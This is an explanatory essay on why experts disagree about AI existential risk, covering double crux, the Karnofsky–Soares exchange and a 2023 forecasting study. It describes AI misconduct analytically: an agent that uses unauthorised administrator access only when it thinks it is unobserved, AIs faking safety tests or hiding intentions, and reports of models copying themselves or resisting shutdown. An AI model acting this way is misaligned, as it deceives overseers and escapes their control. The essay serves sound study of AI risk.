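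An AI's ability also determines which problems are worth worrying about. A chatbot may misunderstand what its users want. A superintelligence would understand them very well, and could probably write better ethics papers than any philosopher, but it might not care. Secret plans to gain power are a serious danger only if the AI is capable enough to carry them out. Someone who worries mainly about misunderstandings and someone who worries mainly about secret plans may be thinking of different systems and agree about both.

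*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two outlooks, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". Experts' outlooks were strongly related to the timelines they preferred for developing AGI. Those who had never heard of terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals give an AI the same reasons to seek power, were less worried and more likely to think of AI as a tool. These are only correlations. Not knowing the arguments may be why some experts are unworried, but others may never have looked into them because they weren't worried to begin with.

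This explanation differs from a level mismatch because both people are making claims about particular systems. To tell the two explanations apart, someone could ask both people to consider the same AI, such as one that matches but does not surpass the best human researchers at every task. If their estimates of the danger then converge, they had been picturing different AIs. If one person still talks about capable minds in general while the other talks about how developers trained this one, there is a difference of level as well. Carlsmith's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares was partly about AIs of different ability.

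### Do they mean the same thing by alignment?

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three goals that researchers call alignment:

- **Task reliability:** the AI does what its developers or users want.
- **Social judiciousness:** the AI, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends.
- **Takeover avoidance:** a very capable AI does not pursue goals that would lead it to take control from people.

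A system that recommends videos could get as many clicks as possible, as its developers intended, while making its users addicted or politically polarised. It would be aligned with its developers' intentions but not with its users' interests. People could therefore agree about everything a company's systems do and still disagree about whether the company has made progress on alignment.

Jha and colleagues think the problem is more than verbal, because work towards one goal can set back another. Stopping a chatbot from stating falsehoods makes it more reliable and means it spreads less misinformation, but a better-informed AI might also be better at scheming against its overseers. Training a model until its visible reasoning never looks objectionable might please users but teach the model to hide what it intends. They offer these as examples and do not measure how often such conflicts occur.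 They suggest testing whether methods that reduce false statements also improve the abilities an AI would need for scheming.

They also argue that the disagreement is partly about facts. Almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they say, so researchers who put the other goals first must find a takeover implausible. This is too strong, since a researcher could consider a takeover fairly likely but work on present harms because those are easier to reduce. But it probably applies to many critics, including those who have called the worry "nonsense".

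Definitions caused only 4% of the root conflicts about existential risk in the podcast study. That suggests the guests seldom disagreed over the meanings of words, but it doesn't rule out confusion about "alignment". The models had already sorted the conclusions by topic, so conclusions from guests who used the word for something other than preventing a catastrophe may have ended up in a different group.

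Chalmers's method of banning a word would distinguish a dispute about the word from a level mismatch, which would remain even without the word. Two people could stop saying "aligned" and ask whether a system follows instructions, whether it harms society and whether it might try to take over. If they agree on all three, they were arguing about the word.

### Can the same evidence push people apart?

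In September 2018, Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh testified to a Senate committee about her accusation that he had sexually assaulted her. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) compares polls from before and after the hearing. Beforehand, 32% of Americans believed Ford, 26% believed Kavanaugh and 42% were unsure. A few days later, the figures were 45%, 33% and 22%. Most Democrats believed Ford and most Republicans believed Kavanaugh.

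The researchers argue that evidence can divide people in this way even if they all reason correctly, because they interpret it using their other beliefs. An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen with an AI safety test. A safe AI has a 60% chance of passing, because it sometimes makes innocent mistakes. A dangerous AI has a 90% chance if it can recognise the test and fake good behaviour, but only a 20% chance if it can't.

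| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a dangerous AI could fake the test | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that a dangerous AI would pass | 27% | 83% |
| Chance that this AI is dangerous, before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that this AI is dangerous, after it passes | 31% | 58% |

The two people agreed about the danger at first, saw the same result and updated correctly, but ended up disagreeing. They would do better to discuss whether an AI could recognise the test than to argue about whether passing is a good sign. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public evidence can push rational people towards opposite extremes on several questions at once, but that some stronger forms of polarisation are impossible if everyone reasons correctly.

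Freeborn and colleagues looked for signs of this process in 3,051 discussions on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to any reply that changes it. Replies that conceded a point or showed empathy were more likely to earn a badge, and replies that attacked the argument or changed the subject were less likely to. The researchers suggest that concessions may help people agree on background beliefs first, so that they interpret the evidence the same way.

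That is possible, but the study didn't measure anyone's background beliefs. People may also concede more to posters who already seem close to changing their minds. Language models did most of the labelling of replies. The forum also attracts people who are open to persuasion, so the pattern might not hold in a public argument about AI.

Ngo and Yudkowsky's argument about Covid-19 may be an example of evidence dividing people, since they drew opposite lessons about governments from the same pandemic. But nobody recorded what each of them had expected beforehand, which we would need to know to distinguish this explanation from a level mismatch. If two people give estimates before and after seeing the same result, and the estimates move in opposite directions, their background beliefs are probably responsible, because a difference of level gives them no reason to do so. A result from one chatbot,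 for example, should change both people's views of that chatbot much more than their views of AI in general.

### Do they share enough to argue at all?

Fogelin (2005; first published 1985) argues in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* that people can argue productively only if they already agree about a great deal. Two people planning errands can settle whether to buy the fish or the ice cream last, because both want the fish fresh and the ice cream frozen, and both know the local traffic. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, because both trust the record book.

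A deep disagreement, in Fogelin's sense, is a clash between the basic principles behind people's arguments. It continues after both sides have answered all the ordinary criticisms, and facts don't settle it. In the dispute over racial quotas, one of his examples, opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. The two sides could agree about all the history and statistics and still disagree.

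Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* similarly interprets the debate about existential risk as a disagreement over how to reason when almost everything is uncertain. The podcast study contains a possible example of this. Andreessen dismissed arguments about extinction as religious speculation because he thought nobody could test them, while Yudkowsky described step by step how an AI might escape. Koçak and colleagues concluded that the two disagreed partly about what counts as evidence. They acknowledge that their five types don't separate such disputes from disputes about AI itself.

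Hanson's demand for tested abstractions and Ngo's demand for advance predictions were also about what counts as evidence. But facts had some influence in both debates. Hanson said what evidence would change his approach, and Yudkowsky conceded a point because of deep learning. Fogelin himself cautioned that deep disagreements may not be common. Philosophers also dispute whether argument can resolve them. Henderson explains in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (2020) that Feldman rejects the idea that people's basic principles are unusually hard to argue about.

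The best way to tell a deep disagreement from a level mismatch is to state the hidden premise and see whether both sides can say what evidence would support it. In a level mismatch, they should be able to. Ngo and Yudkowsky, for example, quickly agreed that the old argument about recursive self-improvement lacked a premise, and they could then discuss that premise. Fogelin considered stating the hidden premise as a remedy for deep disagreements and doubted that it would work. Someone who says that a fetus is a person may hold that belief as part of a religious tradition, so stating it openly just reveals more beliefs that the other side rejects.

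## What can a search for cruxes resolve?

Stating a hidden premise is most useful when two people disagree about it and can find out whether it is true. Double crux is a method for looking for such premises. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, published it in 2016 in a post by the instructor Duncan Sabien.

A crux for a belief is a second belief whose falsehood would be enough to change the person's mind about the first. Suppose one person thinks that middle schools should have uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. The statement "uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes" is a double crux if:

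- the two people disagree about it
- the supporter would stop supporting uniforms if it turned out to be false
- the opponent would stop opposing them if it turned out to be true.

CFAR taught the search in five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. A difference in confidence will do, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining the terms and picking a test case. Whether Steve should have said hello yesterday is easier to settle than whether he should be more sociable.
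3. Look for double cruxes. Each person lists their own cruxes separately and then they compare lists, or they search together by saying what would change their minds.
4. Imagine the answer coming out each way. If either person still has doubts about what would follow, they probably haven't found the real crux.
5. Repeat. The double crux often becomes the new disagreement, until the two reach something they can look up or test.

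In *Double Crux*, a later version for the workshop handbook, Sabien counts the search as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements. For example, two people who disagree about school uniforms might agree that schools should have them if they prevent bullying, and shouldn't otherwise. They can then look at the evidence on bullying.

### From a claim about minds to a test of one agent

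Suppose a pessimist says that AI agents that plan well seek power, and an engineer replies that the agent her team is about to release doesn't seek power. Both claims could be true, so they agree to talk only about her agent.

"Seek power" is still vague, so they replace it with the prediction that, within a year, the agent will use access that nobody has allowed it to use while managing customers' servers. The pessimist gives this a 70% chance and the engineer gives it 30%.

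They then list their reasons. The pessimist thinks that extra access is useful for almost any task, and that training punished only the overstepping that people noticed. The engineer points out that the agent has completed 10,000 test tasks without overstepping. Comparing lists, they notice that people were visibly monitoring all of those tests. This suggests that whether the agent's restraint depends on believing it is being watched is a double crux. If it does, the engineer will stop trusting her test results, and if it doesn't, the pessimist will accept that this agent is probably safe to release.

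An experiment could answer that. The team gives the agent 1,000 server tasks and leaves an administrator's password where the agent will find it, though none of the tasks require it. In half the tasks the agent sees a notice that everything is being recorded, and in the other half it sees a notice that recording has failed. The two people agree beforehand that 5 uses of the password in the first half and 50 in the second would show that the agent's restraint depends on being watched, and that similar numbers in both halves would show that it doesn't. If the agent might recognise the experiment as a test, they have to repeat the search for cruxes with that as the new question.

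The answer would help the team decide whether to release this agent. It would do much less to settle the claim they started with, because the pessimist could still believe that most agents that plan well seek power.

### Why the two lists may not overlap

The search worked here because the pessimist was willing to discuss one agent. When two sides argue at different levels of abstraction, each is likely to list cruxes at its own level. Someone defending a claim about a class of systems usually has no single observable crux, since a tendency can hold despite any one exception. The pessimist's reasons for the general claim might come from evolution, game-playing programs and the theory of planning, and no result from one company's agent would overturn them all.

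The engineer, by contrast, has too many weak cruxes. Suppose she starts at even odds that her agent is safe and has eight independent reasons to think so, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together they make her 96% confident. If the pessimist refutes one completely, she is still 94% confident. CFAR's post describes a similar case, in which people have "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". An opponent would have to refute four of them to change such a person's mind. The post advises people in this position to say so and carry on in whatever way seems best.

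A quick way to test a supposed crux is to compare someone's confidence in it with their confidence in the conclusion. Someone who would give up the conclusion if they stopped believing the crux can't consistently be more confident in the conclusion than in the crux. A person who is 90% sure that AI will be dangerous but only 60% sure that it will hide its intentions must have other reasons for expecting danger, so hiding isn't a crux for them in the strict sense.

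Lewis (2017), in *Contra double crux*, argued that double cruxes are rare on subjects where reasonable people differ. One person's crux may not matter to the other, or they may agree on which way a consideration points but not on how strongly. Dan, who worked at the organisation behind the method, thought it especially useful for certain disputes. Most of these were practical choices between people with similar aims, such as whether to revive the forum LessWrong or start a new site, or what two co-founders' start-up should focus on.

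One of the workshop instructors defended the method with an example about gravity. A person has many reasons, including textbooks and school experiments, to think that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared. If they learn that they are on the Moon, all these reasons become irrelevant at once, although none of them was wrong.

A linking premise can have the same effect. The engineer's 10,000 successful tests are reassuring only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. So people who suspect a level mismatch should look for cruxes among the premises that connect their claims, because resolving one of these can affect many reasons at once. But some of these premises, such as "a superintelligence will resemble today's models in whatever makes them safe", may be impossible to test until it is too late to use the answer.

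### Restating, exhibiting and finding the delta

Banning a disputed word, as Chalmers suggests, can help with the second step. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, whose analysts at the CIA in the 1950s agreed to put the phrase "serious possibility" in a report. Kent then discovered that the probabilities they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. If he had banned the phrase and asked for a number, the disagreement would have been obvious from the start. The same thing could easily happen to two people who agree that AI poses a "serious risk". Restating a claim removes only the confusion about words, so the pessimist and the engineer were still 40 percentage points apart after they stopped saying "seek power".

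Vaniver's defence of mainlines also relied on giving a single concrete case that has every claimed property at once. In Soares's toy version, a person who says they can picture a number that is both odd and even has to produce one, and pointing to 7 and 14 isn't enough. The physicist Richard Feynman did something similar when mathematicians described a theorem to him. He imagined an object that met each condition as they stated it, then checked the theorem against that object.

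It is fair to ask someone with a hopeful story about AI to describe one system that has all the properties the story requires. The description would at least show that nobody has spotted a contradiction between those properties, although it wouldn't show that anyone is likely to build the system. It is just as fair to ask this of a pessimist whose story needs an AI clever enough to deceive its developers, who must also be careless enough to miss every sign.

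In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth prefers to look for a delta rather than a crux. A crux is a belief that would change someone's mind about one conclusion, while a delta is the smallest change to one person's model that reproduces most of the other person's conclusions. He pictures two people's views of the world as computer programs that are identical except for one setting, which is 5 in one program and 0.3 in the other. The programs' outputs might differ on many questions, and the useful step is to find that setting.

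Wentworth guessed that his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds end up using many of the same concepts. He mostly accepts it, and gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is right to reject it. If the hypothesis is badly wrong, he thinks, nobody could reliably express a human instruction in terms the AI uses, and a 99% chance of doom seems reasonable to him.

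Yudkowsky replied that an AI might well have a concept of electrons like ours, but he expected much larger differences in concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as human values. He guessed that more of the disagreement came from his doubt that current methods can reliably point an AI at any goal its builders choose, even one it can represent. Wentworth answered that he shares this doubt, so it could hardly be what divided them. Wentworth's delta remained a guess, but proposing it helped him discover that they agreed on something Yudkowsky thought they disputed.

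A delta may still be hard to test. In a discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* about how easily people can check delegated work, one participant said a view was very testable but would take a lot of work to test, because it made weak claims about many things rather than precise claims about a few. Claims about whole classes often have this problem.

### When should an answer bring people closer?

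Even a question that both people consider important may not be worth asking if the aim is to reduce their disagreement. Suppose the pessimist and the engineer agree on the chance *p* that the agent's restraint depends on being watched. Let *D*₁ be the pessimist's estimate of the risk minus the engineer's if the answer is yes, and *D*₀ the same difference if the answer is no. Each person's estimate today is the average of what they would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. It follows that:

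- gap now = |*pD*₁ + (1 − *p*)*D*₀|
- expected gap after the answer = *p*|*D*₁| + (1 − *p*)|*D*₀|

On average, the gap between the pessimist and the engineer can't be smaller after they learn the answer than it is now. If the pessimist would be more worried than the engineer after either answer, the expected gap equals the current one. If one answer would leave the pessimist more worried and the other would leave the engineer more worried, these differences partly cancel now but won't once they learn the answer, so they should expect to end up further apart.

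In both cases below, the pessimist starts at 70% and the engineer at 30%.

| | Chance that the answer is yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Estimate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **They agree about the crux** | | | | |
| Pessimist | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Engineer | 50% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| **They disagree about the crux** | | | | |
| Pessimist | 75% | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| Engineer | 25% | 90% | 10% | 30% |

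When the two people agree about the crux, the gap widens to 50 points if the answer is yes and narrows to 30 if it is no. Both would learn something about the agent, but because the two answers are equally likely, the expected gap stays at 40 points. When they disagree about the crux but agree on what each answer would mean, either answer removes the gap.

This is why a double crux is defined as something the two people disagree about. If they interpret the answer in the same way, it reduces their disagreement by the difference between their probabilities for the crux, multiplied by how far the answer would move them. Here that is 50 points times 0.8, or 40 points. By the same formula, the Olympiad bet could have removed less than two points of disagreement about hard takeoff, since Christiano and Yudkowsky were only 8 points apart on the medal and Christiano expected the result to move him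 by about 20 points.

Learning the answer to a crux narrows a disagreement in expectation only if the two people disagree about the crux. Even then, if they also interpret the answer very differently, that difference can outweigh the narrowing.

### What did Karnofsky and Soares find?

In late 2022, Soares had a long written exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky summarised it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and Soares reviewed the summary. They probably spent more time on the summary than on the conversation. Karnofsky thought this made sense, because condensing an argument often exposes misunderstandings.

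Soares thought training an AI to do important original research would be dangerous by default. The AI would pick up habits that help with almost any ambitious project, such as gathering resources, keeping its options open and avoiding being turned off. The AI would need much more training to learn to avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon, in every situation. Both Soares and Karnofsky expected this result if people mainly rewarded AIs for increasingly impressive achievements, but Karnofsky thought gentler training might avoid it.

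To test this, Karnofsky described a deliberately simple and safe method. Developers would make GPT-3 about 1,000 times larger, then train it by reward for around ten episodes to act exactly like a particular alignment researcher. The two agreed that a perfect copy of such a person should be safe. Karnofsky said that if this method had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, the world might get lucky. If the chance was 10% or less, he would think people needed a large advance in alignment.

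Soares argued that the method would still go wrong. When researchers reach the limits of existing knowledge, they have to step back and ask what they are trying to do. An AI that learned to predict researchers doing this would learn to reconsider its own goals, and might then reach situations so unlike its training that its restraint no longer held. Without that ability, it would imitate the researchers' surface habits and make no progress. Soares was about 85% confident that the difficulty was real. Karnofsky could imagine somebody who had studied it in more detail reaching perhaps 70%, but he wasn't persuaded.

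They discussed two possible cruxes:

| Question | Karnofsky | Soares | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does important alignment research require an AI to reflect on and revise its aims? | Probably not | Yes | Whether unreflective AIs produce impressive alignment research |
| Could a realistic amount of training make an AI reliably avoid terrible actions? | It could be easy | Probably not before the AI is dangerous | None |

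Karnofsky thought the question about reflection might be more important, because if he came to agree with Soares about it, he would also find reliable restraint much less plausible. He couldn't suggest a test for the question about restraint. Soares thought the hard part shows up only in situations unlike any in training.

On the disagreement about reflection, Karnofsky proposed evidence that should shift Soares's view and his own. Soares should update if an AI became the main contributor to an alignment paper as good as the weaker ones on a list of existing work, provided that the AI was trained with methods similar to those of the time and still seemed silly in many ways. Karnofsky would update if papers as interesting as an average one in *Science* or *Nature* fairly often had AIs as lead authors, but AIs produced nothing comparable in alignment.

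Soares welcomed the attempt to be explicit but was less hopeful about a clear signal. Many people have had high hopes for alignment research that he considers obviously hopeless. Karnofsky saw that, as a result, if he found an AI's paper impressive and Soares didn't, each would think that events supported his own view, or at least didn't count against it. As in the derivation, they could agree on how likely such papers were and still learn nothing that brought their views closer, because they disagreed about what the papers would show.

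AI has since proved major theorems, which may partly meet the scientific part of Karnofsky's condition. The rest depends on how good AI's alignment research is, and he expected the two men to judge that differently. A later reader of the post, citing OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, noted that training by reward had come to look more important than it does in Karnofsky's example. Models that have had a lot of such training therefore provide weaker evidence about the method the two men discussed.

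The exchange also showed that Soares's confidence came from imagining many rounds of a game. In each round, he names a way for the AI to go wrong, and an opponent names something in the training data that would have prevented it. They continue until one of them has to propose something far-fetched. Soares expected to win. He admitted that it was hard to agree on whose proposals were more far-fetched, and suspected that his answer was frustrating. Karnofsky's picture of how creative work happens didn't require the kind of reflection Soares described. The later reader called this part of the dispute a "battle of intuitions" and thought neither side had a decisive case.

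Karnofsky came away understanding an argument that was new to him, and he thought alignment could plausibly turn out to be very hard in the way it described. But he wasn't sure that his probability of doom had changed at all.

Soares said that his near-certainty of doom did not rest on this claim, because he saw several separate ways for things to go wrong. With invented numbers, if five independent dangers each had a 60% chance of causing disaster, disaster would be 99% likely, and eliminating one danger would lower that only to 97%. So even a perfect test of the crux they found might have had little effect on their disagreement about doom.

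### How good is the evidence that double crux works?

There is very little controlled evidence on whether searching for cruxes works. Sabien writes in the handbook version that the method "has yet to receive formal study", and the best support for it comes from people who taught it.

One instructor described an informal comparison at a workshop. Half the participants learned double crux, and the other half discussed how truth-seeking conversations go wrong and what good ones need. The instructor reported, without giving figures, that the double crux group was noticeably better at resolving disagreements afterwards. However, only that group had learned to turn a disagreement into specific predictions, so the benefit may have come from this step and not from the search for cruxes. Another instructor had seen the method resolve disagreements completely, but mostly between staff who knew it very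 well.

Two controlled studies from 2026 tested related ideas on AI models instead of people. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level multiple-choice question. In one condition, the models debated and had to defend their original answers. In the other, they looked for the crux of their disagreement and could change their minds. A weaker model then read the exchange and chose an answer. It was right 62.1% of the time after the search for cruxes and 49.2% after the debate.

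This is encouraging, but the experiment didn't separate the effect of looking for a crux from the effect of being allowed to concede. The final answer was right 62.1% of the time, while the stronger model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time before any discussion. A judge who knew which model was stronger would therefore have done slightly better by ignoring the exchange. The cooperating models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer in roughly a third of cases. Jiang and colleagues call these "agreement traps". With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than the search for cruxes.

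The third step of double crux assumes that people can say what their own cruxes are. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether language models can. A model used scouting reports to forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times. The researchers compared every pair of forecasts to find the factual questions on which they differed and whose answers could have changed the prediction. They also asked the model to predict these questions in advance from the same reports.

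When questions that meant the same thing were grouped together, 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and a real one. Shuffling the labels at random would have given 39.2%. The models did worse than chance because their predictions tended to cluster around different subjects from the real disagreements. On 15 questions about politics, economics and science, the figures were 39.9% for the models and 70.9% for random shuffling.

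Before one game, for example, the model predicted that a crux would be whether free throws were decisive, but its forecasts actually differed on points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The first point seems more general than the second, so Reber and colleagues also asked for more specific cruxes. The overlap stayed at about 17%, which suggests that the model was predicting the wrong subjects, not just describing the right ones too vaguely.

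They also report results from CruxBench, which scores a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. The strongest model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a baseline that picks the time of the answer at random. People may know their own reasons better than these models do, and two people who disagree differ in more ways than repeated forecasts from one model do. Reber and colleagues say a study with human participants would be needed to find out whether the cruxes extracted from a model's forecasts help a person forecast better.

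## What happened when adversarial collaboration was tried on AI risk?

In 2023, researchers asked people who disagreed strongly about AI risk to find their cruxes, then measured how much each crux could be expected to change anyone's mind. This was an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly design a test of their dispute or write a report on it.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration". He disliked the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder in academic journals, in which hardly anyone admits a mistake. He used the method himself in a dispute about income and happiness. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rises with income but levels off at about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed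 the newer data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers mediating. In 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among the least happy fifth of people, at around $100,000, and continues to rise for the rest. Each man had reported a pattern that held for some people as if it held for people in general.

In adversarial collaboration, opposing scientists design decisive tests together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) summarise the usual steps in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Each side first shows it can describe the other's view fairly. The two sides then agree in advance on what data would move each towards the other, often with a neutral umpire. The psychologist Cory Clark (2022) argues that without such collaboration, scholars tend to "die convinced of their own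 accuracy", partly because they can adjust their methods until the results suit them.

Even with these rules, few people abandon their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had tried the method whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% gave a more complicated answer. One respondent in the last group said the studies had shown when their collaborator's intuition holds and when their own does, much like the result about income.

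The need to agree on a test can also lead opponents to choose a less relevant one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, part of a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that a test on which every theory makes a prediction may concern something peripheral to all of them. The problem is worse for AI risk because nobody can run an experiment on the year 2100. Opponents have to find something both sides consider relevant that they can observe much sooner.

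### Eight weeks of argument

The 2023 project followed a larger one in 2022, for which the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast risks to humanity and try to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk. Others thought the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful sceptics.

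To check this, the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. For eight weeks in April and May 2023 they argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky and questioned specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

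They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. But three of them said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI, or because they had thought more about regulation. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and politicians were starting to pay attention. So the fall from 25% to 20% is poor evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone.

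One sceptic found a mistake in their own reasoning. They had put the risk at one in 100 million, but also saw about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change that forecast, almost certainly upwards. Someone who expects to become more worried should already be more worried, so the sceptic multiplied the forecast by ten, and later by ten again.

### How much is a crux worth?

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. They then asked everyone how likely each event was and how it would affect their estimate of the risk.

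An event may be alarming but so unlikely that nobody should expect to learn much by waiting for it. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore used a measure called value of information, which weights the change in a person's view by how likely it is. In their example, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a certain piece of good news has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. If it arrives, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25), but the person will know more either way.

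Suppose the person's estimate moves from *p* to *q*. The measure counts the information gained as

*D* = *q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

This is about 0.178 bits if the good news arrives and 0.008 bits if it doesn't. The value of the question is the weighted average, 0.2 × 0.178 + 0.8 × 0.008, or about 0.042 bits. An oracle who said for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would provide 0.81 bits, so this crux is worth about 5% as much.

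Among the participants' own best cruxes, the most informative question was about 5% as informative as an oracle for the median concerned person, and nearly 10% for the median sceptic. However, a sceptic would learn much less from an oracle, because sceptics are already almost sure of the answer. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 1%, because a higher chance would make the average of their possible future estimates more than 0.1%.

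Several popular topics had no value for the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI before release. More surprisingly, they also included whether four peer-reviewed studies would show AI models in different fields pursuing sub-goals useful for almost any aim, such as acquiring resources. One concerned participant thought this would be easy to demonstrate and so would prove little. A sceptic thought such results would mean only that people wouldn't trust AI to act on its own.

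### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the two groups together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar testing group would conclude that the best AI models could make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild".

The median concerned participant thought this had a 25% chance of happening, and the median sceptic 1%. To estimate how much the answer would narrow the gap, Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. The median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael, gave these figures:

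| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Combining the two people's odds gives a 22% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. At those odds, the gap between the two people is expected to shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%.

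Even this depends on whose probability is used. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's figure of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. The answer is likely to narrow the gap only if Yael is overestimating the chance that the abilities will appear. This fits the rule that resolving a crux narrows a gap in expectation only when people disagree about the crux.

Blake and Yael would also converge. If evaluators find nothing by 2030, Yael will be somewhat less worried. If they find all three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate will rise, but only from 0.1% to 1%. Some concerned participants would be reassured by that finding, because evaluators would have caught the problem in time.

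The question remains open until the end of 2030. In tests, some models have tried to copy themselves or resisted being shut down, but a positive answer requires evaluators to conclude that models can do all three things effectively, in the real world or something very like it. The wording could still cause trouble, because "avoid being shut down" might require only that an AI run several copies of itself that restart one another, or it might require the far harder task of breaking into secure data centres and spreading across them. One sceptic had already pointed out that the abilities might appear only in a very weak form.

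People may also disagree about what a measurement means. METR (2025) gave this as a reason for the survey it ran with the institute, which asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how AI progress and society would change after several hypothetical developments.

### Whose change of mind would matter?

Both groups' most informative questions included whether people they trusted would change their minds, but otherwise had little in common. Concerned participants cared most about alignment research, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and whether AI would seek power in practice.

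One question was whether, by 2030, at least three of five alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The five were Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah, who all took part in the disputes described earlier, and Neel Nanda. If at least three halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Learning the answer would be expected to widen the median pair's disagreement by about 10%, because the researchers probably won't change their minds, which would leave the concerned person slightly more worried.

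Sceptics, in turn, would learn most from finding out whether the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament had raised their estimate of extinction risk to 5% or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think people in both groups probably assumed that if someone whose reasoning they trusted changed their mind, that person must have learned something important. They don't think either group was planning to copy its peers.

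Economic growth was another poor test of who is right. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Of the 22 participants, ten said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried and four said it would make no difference. Growth that fast could mean that AI had become dangerously powerful, or that people had learned to control very powerful AI. So if output doubles as Christiano predicted, that will help settle his dispute with Yudkowsky over takeoff, but may do little to show how dangerous AI is.

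### Did they misunderstand each other?

At the end of the project, everyone listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Concerned participants attributed the same arguments to them. Sceptics could also explain why alignment might be hard and why competition might make companies careless.

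This is good evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't heard or understood each other, but weaker evidence against the idea that they were arguing at different levels of abstraction. A loan officer could repeat the restaurant owner's argument about location perfectly and still think it contradicted the failure rate. Some participants also complained that the other group misunderstood them, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups "often talk past each other".

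The groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. Sceptics doubted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems. Concerned participants gave more weight to theory and often had no detailed answer when sceptics asked how a catastrophe would happen.

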